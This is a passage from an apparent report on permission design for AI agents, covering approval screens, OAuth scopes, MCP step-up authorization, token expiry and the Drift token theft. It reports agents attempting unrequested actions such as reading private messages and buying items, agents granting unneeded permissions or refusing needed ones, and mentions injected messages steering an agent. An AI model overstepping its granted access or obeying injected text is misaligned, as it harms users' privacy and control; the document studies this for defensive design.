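For now, most agent companies have to use broad scopes and explain them in a few sentences of their own. The best evidence on how such explanations affect users' decisions comes from phones. Cao, Xia and colleagues (2021), in *A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement*, followed 1,719 Android users in ten countries and regions for 30 days and recorded about 36,000 permission decisions on their own phones. People were more than twice as likely to deny a request they hadn't expected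 as one they had. They denied 15.4% of requests that came without an explanation and 7.1% of those that came with one.

The second result doesn't prove that explanations cause approval. Developers who explain their requests may also make better apps, though the difference remained when the researchers controlled for other factors. Some refusals may also be missing from the count, because an app never makes the official request if the user declines in the app's own explanation box.

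In *Explanation Beats Context* (2021), an online study with 473 participants, Elbitar, Schilling and colleagues found that explaining a permission request had a stronger effect when the app did it upfront. They also found that no single way of asking suited everyone.

In *The Power of Words*, Elbitar, Hart and Bugiel (2025) examined a sample of 720 sentences that developers of popular Android apps wrote about permissions. Of these, 58% named a specific feature that needed the permission, 12% were vague, and 30% gave no purpose. Only about 2% offered an alternative for people who preferred to refuse.

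The researchers then tested different wordings on 960 people. One version was "We would like access to your camera for the app to work correctly." Another stated that the app could not scan documents without the camera, and promised that no personal data would leave the phone. The second version won more approvals, and people felt better informed and more in control. But they could not check the promise. A false promise might well have been just as effective, and would have left the people who believed it worse informed than before.

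Alice could read an honest reason for the access and still not know that the agent can open a message from 2019, so an approval screen also has to state the consequences. There is much less evidence about describing consequences in plain words, which the Drive experiment did not test. It tested only labels and personal data.

### Getting the important line noticed

A well-written sentence doesn't help if the reader skips it. In *Your Attention Please*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013) tested ways to prevent this. They asked people to review online games, one of which led to what looked like a genuine installation window. The publisher was shown as Microsoft to some people and as "Miicr0s0ft" to others. In a second experiment, some people saw a request to store a website cookie, and others saw a request for access to all files and folders.

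In some versions, people could not continue until they had waited for the letters of the important line to appear, moved the mouse across it, or retyped it. In the first experiment, the researchers' preferred versions cut the share of people who chose the less safe option by up to half. The second experiment showed effects of similar size, but with fewer participants.

In a third experiment, people clicked through the same window many times before its key line changed to something important. Those who had to interact with the line were two to three times as likely to make an informed decision as those who saw the plain window. This is encouraging for people who have connected many services and no longer read the access requests. Retyping a line would be too annoying for ordinary use, as the researchers expected.

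Highlighting a line in an access request helps only if that line warrants attention. *Safety Nudges* (2026), a study of warnings inside AI chats, found that people valued warnings that named a specific problem, fitted the conversation and matched the seriousness of a possible mistake. Thirteen participants complained about false, irrelevant, inconsistent or overly cautious warnings, and 13 complained about repetitive, intrusive or badly timed ones.

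### An approval screen for Alice

The following page could appear in the agent product, just before Google's own screen.

An approval screen can list what a grant allows beyond the user's request. Suppose a user asks an agent to find the meeting requests in this week's mail and add them to a calendar. The screen would show that the agent will open all of this week's messages, because it has to read each one to find out whether it is about a meeting. It would then list what else the access allows: the agent could open all older mail, and new mail for as long as Gmail stays connected, and could send text from any message to other people by putting it in a calendar invitation. The user could have the meetings added to a new calendar, which gives the agent no access to existing appointments. If the user chose the existing calendar instead, the agent could check for clashes, but it could also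 change or delete any appointment the user can edit, including on calendars shared by other people. A user who would rather not connect could paste the messages into the chat and add the meetings the agent lists. The screen would link to everything the access allows, and its buttons would be labeled "Let the agent read all my mail" and "Cancel". A note would tell the user that Google will ask for confirmation and that it calls the mail permission "View your email messages and settings".

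The user's request comes first because people can mistake the task they give an agent for a limit on what it can do. Putting the request directly above the list of what else the agent could do makes the difference hard to miss. *Safety Nudges* supports fitting a warning to what the person is doing, but nobody has tested this arrangement.

The sentence about this week's messages covers access that Alice doesn't expect but the job needs. It gives a specific reason before she decides, as the phone studies recommend.

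The next two lines describe actions, because labelling a permission "unneeded" had no effect in the Drive experiment, and they follow the order of the earlier ranking. The company should check that the agent can also send invitations from a new calendar. If it can't, the company should move the first line to the second option. Google could add the subject line of one old message as an example, but the agent company can't.

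The calendar question is the most useful part of the page because its first option removes access and its second explains it. The question draws on the results for OAuthHub and for the graded list. Neither option is preselected, and the main button doesn't work until Alice picks one, so she has to stop at the line about her appointments, much as people in the warning experiments had to stop at the publisher's name. By clicking, she also makes a decision, which she wouldn't do by retyping a line.

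The offer to paste messages lets her get the job done even if she refuses access. Few phone apps make such an offer, and there is little evidence about its effect, but it adds only one line. Mail settings go behind the link to the full list because they ranked last. The button names the broadest permission she is granting, so even someone who reads only the buttons learns that the agent can read all her mail. The last line prepares her for Google's wording.

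The evidence for the parts of this page comes from different kinds of software, and the parts might work less well together. A fair test would give people a real task and then ask them what the agent can now do. It would also include some grants with no unexpected access, to check whether the page makes people refuse those too.

### Lost users, unread pages and self-serving explanations

Companies may reasonably fear that a page like this would scare people away from a useful tool. If acceptance fell from 0.39 to 0.161, as it did between the ordinary screen and the inferences, a company would lose more than half of the people who would otherwise have connected. Some of those people would be making a mistake by declining, because a small risk can be worth taking for a tool that saves an hour a week.

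But the fall came from screens that offered no smaller grant. In the OAuthHub survey, where the apps requested less access, likely refusals dropped by more than half for every app. If the line about deleting appointments alarms Alice, she can choose the new calendar and still become a customer. If the only grant available is broad and she refuses it because she now understands it, the page has worked, even though the company has lost a user.

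Many people won't read the page at all. Among the 16 people in the study by Li and colleagues, only three said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to make prompts go away. The calendar question would slow such people down, but someone in a hurry could still click the first circle and then the button. Only the size of the grant would protect that person, which is another reason to put the smaller option first.

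The explanation may also be wrong. Cao and colleagues cite an analysis of about 83,000 Android apps in which a significant proportion of the stated purposes were incorrect. App stores do little to prevent this. Apple rejects apps that give no reason for a request, but it sets few requirements for what the reason contains. Google reviews what developers declare about their use of data, but acknowledges that it "cannot make determinations on behalf of the developers". Companies also have an obvious incentive to say more about the benefits of access than the risks.

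Having the agent write the explanation would not solve this. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) tested how agents that operate phones answer permission pop-ups. Some readily granted permissions that their task didn't need. When told to work through whether each permission was strictly necessary, the agents almost stopped granting unneeded ones, but they also refused many that they did need. If an agent can't reliably tell which access it needs, it can't reliably explain to Alice why it needs it. If it has already read her mail, an attacker's message could also influence the explanation.

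The safest arrangement is for software to write the lines about what the agent could do and for the tool's maker to supply the reasons. The software should use the service's published table and a fixed set of sentences that people have checked, so that neither the agent nor the maker can leave anything out. The page should make clear that the reasons are the maker's words. Alice would still have to trust the company about why it wants her mail, but she wouldn't have to rely on it to learn what it could do with her mail.

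## What to leave for later approval, and when a grant should end

The approval page can show Alice what access she is granting on the day she connects her accounts, but not what the agent will decide to do in March, which tools it will have by then, or what her mailbox will contain. The usual solution is to grant little at first and let the agent ask for more when a job requires it. This relies on people refusing later requests that go beyond what they asked the agent to do, but in an experiment this August, people often approved such requests.

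### What can change after approval

Agents plan as they work, so Alice's agent may try to email an organiser about a clash nobody knew about when she approved the grant. Salerno and colleagues conclude that permission systems should keep their boundaries in place when an agent changes its plan.

Tools change too. An MCP server sends the agent's software a list of its tools, and the software may reuse that list only for as long as the server permits, as the Model Context Protocol project's blog explained in 2026. The next list may include tools that did not exist when the person approved the server. A scope can also come to allow more than it did, and Model Context Protocol's security guide lists changing what a scope covers without changing its name as a common mistake. The set M(s) of operations that a scope authorises therefore needs a date, because a footprint computed in December may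 be too small by March.

The amount of data in an account can grow after the user approves a grant. Suppose Alice receives 30 messages a day and keeps the agent connected for 285 days, the average that Balash and colleagues found for apps connected to Google accounts. By then the agent can open more than 8,500 messages that arrived after she approved the grant. A user's permissions may also grow. According to Salesforce's *Security Best Practices*, every tool call runs with the permissions of the user who authorised the connection, so if a promotion gives an employee access to more customer records, the agent gets access to them too.

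### Asking for more when the work requires it

The Model Context Protocol has a procedure for widening a grant in stages. Model Context Protocol's change log dates its introduction to November 2025, and the July 2026 revision clarified it. Suppose Alice connects her agent to a web server that stores her files. In the current version of Model Context Protocol's specification, the procedure is roughly this:

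1. The agent's software contacts the server without a token. The server refuses and names the scope it requires, `files:read`.
2. The software sends Alice to an approval page for that scope. She approves, and the agent can read her files.
3. Later, the agent tries to save a file. The server refuses with the error `insufficient_scope` and names `files:write`.
4. The software adds `files:write` to the scopes it has requested before and asks Alice to approve the combined list.
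5. If she approves, the software gets a new token and repeats the attempt. After a few failures it should give up.

The agent asks Alice for write access only when a job needs it, so if no job does, she never grants it. A thief who steals the first token can read her files but not change them. The security guide also warns that people turn down approval pages with too many scopes, so a developer has a commercial reason to request few scopes at first.

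In symbols, if Fₖ is the set of scopes after k requests and Rₖ is the set that the server names in its next refusal, then

Fₖ₊₁ = Fₖ ∪ Rₖ

The procedure adds scopes but never removes them. If Alice's agent needed to write one file in January, it can still write files in December. The software also combines every scope it has *requested*, so one that Alice refused could reappear in a later list.

A practical reason to keep the old scopes is that dropping them can cause repeated approval requests. In *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization*, Soormally tested the protocol's official example program before the July revision, on a server with one tool for reading employee records and another for changing them. When the server required the write scope, the program requested only that scope and lost the read scope. It then had to request the read scope again, which made it lose the write scope, and the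 browser kept opening new approval pages. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the July revision clarified that programs should keep the scopes they requested earlier. This settled what a program should do, but it also means that grants only grow.

A grant meant to start small can also start out broad. If the server's first refusal doesn't specify a scope, the software requests every scope on the server's published list. The security guide defends this because general-purpose agents rarely have enough information to choose scopes, and it leaves the choice to the approval page. Developers are supposed to keep the published list short. If they publish every scope instead, which the guide counts as another common mistake, the software's first request will cover all of them.

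Another gap, according to WorkOS, which sells sign-in software, is that servers have no standard way to require fresh confirmation from a human when the token already covers a call. If someone granted an administrator's scope three hours ago and the agent now calls a tool that deletes a company's main database, the call goes ahead. Alice's calendar has the same problem on a smaller scale. The scope `calendar.events` covers both adding and deleting appointments, so a deletion never triggers a request for more access.

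### Access that shrinks again

Workplace systems have a method that takes permissions back. *Just-in-time access* gives an agent extra permissions only while a particular job needs them. Microsoft's security guidance for agents starts from a familiar failure. A team gives an agent a broad "Reader" role because its first job only involves looking for problems. Then the team wants the agent to fix the problems as well, grants more than the fixes require, and moves on. With just-in-time access, the same team would do the following:

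1. Give the agent its own identity, a named owner, a written purpose and a minimal role that covers only routine reading.
2. When the agent finds something to repair, have it request the extra permission for that repair. A person approves the request if the action could do serious harm, such as deleting or exporting data.
3. Issue the permission with a time limit, for instance as a short-lived token.
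4. Have every system that the agent calls check the permission again.
5. Return the agent to its minimal role when the repair is finished.

Only the permission expires; the identity stays the same, so investigators can still trace who did what. Microsoft warns that temporary access becomes permanent in practice if nothing makes it expire, and advises companies to require a new approval when a workflow changes materially. OWASP's *MCP02:2025* (2025), a guide from a security non-profit, also recommends time-limited tokens and a new check for long-running or recurring tasks.

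Harness, which makes tools for releasing software, goes further in its own product. It creates a token for each run of an agent and deletes it when the run ends, and the token can never have more permissions than the person who started the run. Noyan also argues for fitting an agent's credentials to each task in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*. None of these sources reports how often just-in-time access prevented harm or delayed work. Just-in-time access also requires someone to judge each request for more access, and that person may approve requests too easily.

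### How people answer when the agent asks

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people in the United States who did not work in software. Each supervised an assistant through a scripted simulation of one day, in which it attempted 18 actions. Eleven were part of the day's tasks, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 lounge pass and reading the user's private messages. The whole session took about 11 minutes on average.

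Yan compared three ways of deciding. One group of 34 people approved or refused every action. A language model reviewed the actions beforehand for a second group of 44, let eight run, and left ten to the person, including all seven that went too far. The remaining 35 people set four rules before the day began, choosing "Do it automatically", "Ask me first" or "Never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran without the person being asked.

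Written rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions, 39.6%, compared with 53.9% under automated review and 59.6% when people decided on every action. After adjustment for differences between the actions, rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less than deciding on every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than automated review (3.2 to 25.8). The second difference was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. All three methods allowed nearly all requested actions.

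The rules failed because most of them left the decision until the assistant asked. People chose "Ask me first" for 114 of their 140 rules, "Never" for 16 and "Do it automatically" for 10. The 35 people faced 245 unrequested actions in total, of which 148 ran. Only 15 of those ran automatically, and the other 133 ran after the assistant asked and the person clicked to allow them.

The table gives the share of people who approved each unrequested action when the assistant asked.

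| Unrequested action | Every action | Automated review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
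| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| **All seven** | **40%** | **46%** | **67%** |

The last column slightly overstates approval, because people who had chosen "Never" did not get the question. But if the 31 actions those rules blocked counted as refusals, the approval rate would still be 58%. Yan can't say why people with rules approved more. They may have felt the rules were already protecting them, though people in all three groups reported feeling in control.

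Setting the private information rule to "Never" would have stopped the assistant from reading bank records or private messages, and no task that day required either. Ten people chose "Never", while 23 chose to be asked. People didn't know that no task would need this access when they set the rule, and keeping the decision open must have seemed prudent. Before the day began, Yan had asked everyone about similar situations. The rule-writers later faced 56 questions about actions of a kind they had said the assistant should never take, and approved 24.

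An approval in this study isn't necessarily a mistake. Somebody might be glad of a call to the airport that they hadn't thought to request, and no real money or data was at stake. Recruitment was slightly uneven, because Yan added people to the rule-writing group after the first round. In the original sample, which had only 16 rule-writers, the gaps were even larger, at 25.0 and 19.0 points. The four categories were also very broad. A rule for messages to a particular person might have been easier to settle in advance than one for all messages. "Never" rules also blocked 11 requested actions.

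People often set rules in advance to save time. The rule-writers answered an average of 10.9 questions instead of 18, but setting up the rules used much of the time they saved. Including set-up, they spent 129 seconds on decisions, compared with 142 for people who approved every action, a difference that could be due to chance. The saving would probably grow over weeks of use.

### Sorting tools by what they can do

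Rules such as "never delete anything" require software that can identify which tools delete things. Yan built a program that sits between the agent and an MCP server. When the server lists its tools, a language model (Claude Sonnet 5) reads each tool's name, description and accepted inputs, and labels what the tool can do, how sensitive its data is and whether it affects other people. The program then checks each call against the person's rules and, if several match, applies the strictest. The experiment did not use these labels, because Yan had assigned a category to each of the 18 actions by hand.

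To test the labels, three people classified 120 tools from a collection of 538. Yan used 20 of the tools to refine the instructions and kept the other 100 for the test. The model identified the main action for 90% of these 100, but its complete set of action labels matched the human answer for only 69%. On all 120 tools, the model's complete set matched for 72.5%. Two simpler methods did worse, with 43% for a keyword search and 17% for a division into read, write and administrator access, as in many OAuth scopes.

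Yan then simulated a "never" rule for each kind of action. The classifier failed to stop 14% of the tools that the rule should have blocked, and stopped 4% of those it should have let through. Sending uncertain cases to the person reduced missed blocks to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7%. The improvement was small because the model was usually confident even when it was wrong, and only three of the 120 tools fell below its confidence threshold. When the model classified ten difficult tools ten times each, five received different action labels across runs.

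Yan chose many of these tools because they were ambiguous or risky, so the error rates could be lower on an ordinary set. However, these errors come from tools with accurate descriptions. A tool with a misleading description could do much worse damage, and Shi and colleagues found that about one description in nine conflicted with the code. A product can use such a classifier to decide when to warn someone, but it should prevent deletion by withholding the permission to delete.

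### Which decisions can wait

Even the most careful group in Yan's experiment approved 40% of the actions that nobody had requested. If a company leaves a warning out of the approval page because the agent will ask later, it should expect many people to say yes then. If the job clearly doesn't need a permission, removing it at the start is better than asking about it during the work.

A decision can reasonably wait when it depends on a fact that only the work will reveal. Alice can't decide in advance whether to email an organiser about a clash, because she doesn't know whether there will be one. Brigham, Bagdasarian, Kohno and Roesner give a similar case in which an unknown person asks the agent to forward the details of a family reunion, and the user may be the only one who knows whether that person is a relative.

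"Asking later" can mean two arrangements. In the much safer one, the agent lacks the permission until Alice approves it, and the service refuses any attempt before then. In the other, the agent already has the permission, and its own software is supposed to ask before using it. A bug, a mode such as Claude's Auto, or a thief with the token can bypass that check. For email, the product can use the safer arrangement by leaving `gmail.send` out of the first request. Permission to add appointments also allows deleting them, so unless Alice chooses a separate calendar, she has to rely on the agent's software to ask before deleting any.

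The later question should also show her request next to the action, such as "You asked for this week's meetings to be added to your calendar. The agent wants to read your bank records." Yan's screens described each action accurately but did not mark the ones outside the task. It is unknown whether marking them would help, and labelling permissions as unneeded made no difference in the Google Drive experiment. Yan also suggests that a settings page could preview the actions that "Ask me first" would send back to the person, and that the product could offer a rule for a single recipient after the person has approved several messages to that recipient.

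*Janus* (Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) compared six designs for involving users in permission decisions across three scenarios. User input could significantly strengthen privacy and security, and help from a model could reduce the mental effort, but no design was best everywhere. Yan describes one design as turning a single decision into a broader rule, which did not always suit a later case. Software simulated the users, with three patterns of response, so the comparison shows how the designs handle given answers but not how often real people would give them.

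### Tokens that outlive the job

Asking for approval later does not help once the person has forgotten the connection, because a product with a refresh token can keep renewing its access. Morkonda, van Oorschot and Chiasson (2021) explain in *Exploring Privacy Implications in OAuth Deployments* that the user does not have to approve anything again, and that the app may receive another refresh token each time. An agent needs this kind of ongoing access to sort mail every Monday, but not to add three meetings once.

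The person who approves a grant usually doesn't see the decision about how long it lasts. Under the July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol specification, the agent's software may ask for lasting access by adding a scope called `offline_access`, and the service that issues the tokens decides whether to allow it. The specification tells servers not to require this scope, because no operation depends on it. A product could therefore request it only for recurring jobs. None of the products compared earlier described an end date for its connections to outside accounts.

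The best-documented theft of such tokens involved Drift, Salesloft's AI chat agent for sales teams. Customers had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they kept their sales and support records. Google's investigators reported that an attacker used stolen Drift tokens from 8 to 18 August 2025 to export large amounts of data from many companies (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*). Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

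Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft* reports that, by the company's account, the attacker had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June, then got into Drift's cloud systems and took the customers' tokens from there. Each token let its holder do whatever the customer had allowed Drift to do. The attacker could go directly to Salesforce without tricking the chat agent or any of its users, so a question on the agent's screen could not have stopped this.

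The stolen records also contained credentials for other systems. Larsen and colleagues describe how the attacker searched the records for passwords and for credentials to Amazon's cloud and to Snowflake, a data storage service. A customer who approved "read support cases" had in effect also exposed any password that somebody had pasted into a case, much as Alice's calendar held a recovery code.

On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all the active Drift tokens they knew to be at risk. Eight days later, the investigators confirmed that the attacker had also taken tokens for Drift's email connection and had used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google accounts. Google then cancelled the email tokens. Cancelling the tokens ended the access but could not recover the data already taken, and the investigators told customers to replace any passwords and keys they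 found in that data.

If grants had expired, companies that had tried Drift and abandoned it would have been safe. Narrower grants would have reduced the damage for companies still using it. The thief took tokens from systems that Drift was using, so those companies would have lost a valid token however often Drift renewed it. Nobody has published how many of the stolen tokens belonged to idle connections, and many companies could not easily check their own. Material Security, which sells software for monitoring access grants, reports in The Hacker News that 45% of organisations do nothing to monitor them at scale and another 33% do it by hand.

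### When a new approval is due

A product needs a rule for when to ask Alice again, since asking at every change would train her to click "Allow" and never asking would leave her with an outdated picture. The comparison that produced the first approval page can supply one. The product keeps a record of what she expected and what the page told her, and later subtracts both from what the agent can do now:

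new access = actual access now − (expected access ∪ access shown at approval)

She should get a new question only if this difference isn't empty, or if the grant has expired and a job still needs it.

The record has to describe data in the same terms as the page. If the page listed "all older mail, and new mail for as long as Gmail stays connected" as what the agent could open, a message that arrives tomorrow is not new access. Comparing individual messages would mean asking her a question every few minutes. Her mailbox will keep growing, which is one reason for the end date.

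| What happens | What the product does |
|---|---|
| The agent needs to email an organiser and has no permission to send | Asks before requesting the scope, and explains the clash |
| The company adds a tool, but the token and the first page already covered its operations | Nothing |
| A server adds a tool that can do something new | Keeps the tool off until she approves it |
| She connects a web tool, which in combination with her mail could open other accounts | Asks, and describes the combination |
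| Google widens what a scope allows | Shows her the addition and offers to disconnect |
| A one-off job is finished | Cancels the grant and tells her |
| A recurring job reaches its end date | Stops, and asks her to renew |

The second row covers cases such as Claude's Gmail connector, which began opening attachments this autumn. An honest company would have mentioned attachments on the first page, so it would not need to ask Alice again. It would need to ask her if it had promised on that page that the agent could not open attachments.

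A later approval request should show only what has changed, with a link to the full list. Repeating the whole page would hide the change among lines the user has already seen. The step-up procedure in the Model Context Protocol makes this problem likely, because the software requests the old and new scopes together.

The end date is a matter of judgement. For the meeting requests, it could be the same evening. If Alice wants the job done every Monday, three months might be a sensible compromise, since weekly renewal would be a nuisance and yearly renewal would leave a forgotten connection active for months. If she doesn't answer a renewal request, the access should lapse, because she will notice and renew it if she still uses the agent, and otherwise loses nothing.

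A cancellation has to reach the service that issued the token and cover every overlapping scope. If Alice withdraws `gmail.readonly` but an earlier job left the agent with `gmail.modify`, the agent can still read all her mail. After a cancellation, the product uses the footprint formula to recompute A(F) from the remaining scopes and tells her what the agent can still do. Separate tokens for separate jobs make cancelling easier. The security guide notes that cancelling one very broad token interrupts everything that depends on it, which gives people a reason to put it off.

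The rule can only detect changes that are visible to the product, such as a new tool in the server's list or a wider Google scope in the published table. If another company runs the server, that company can change the code behind an old description without changing anything the product receives. The end date is then the only part of the rule that still works.
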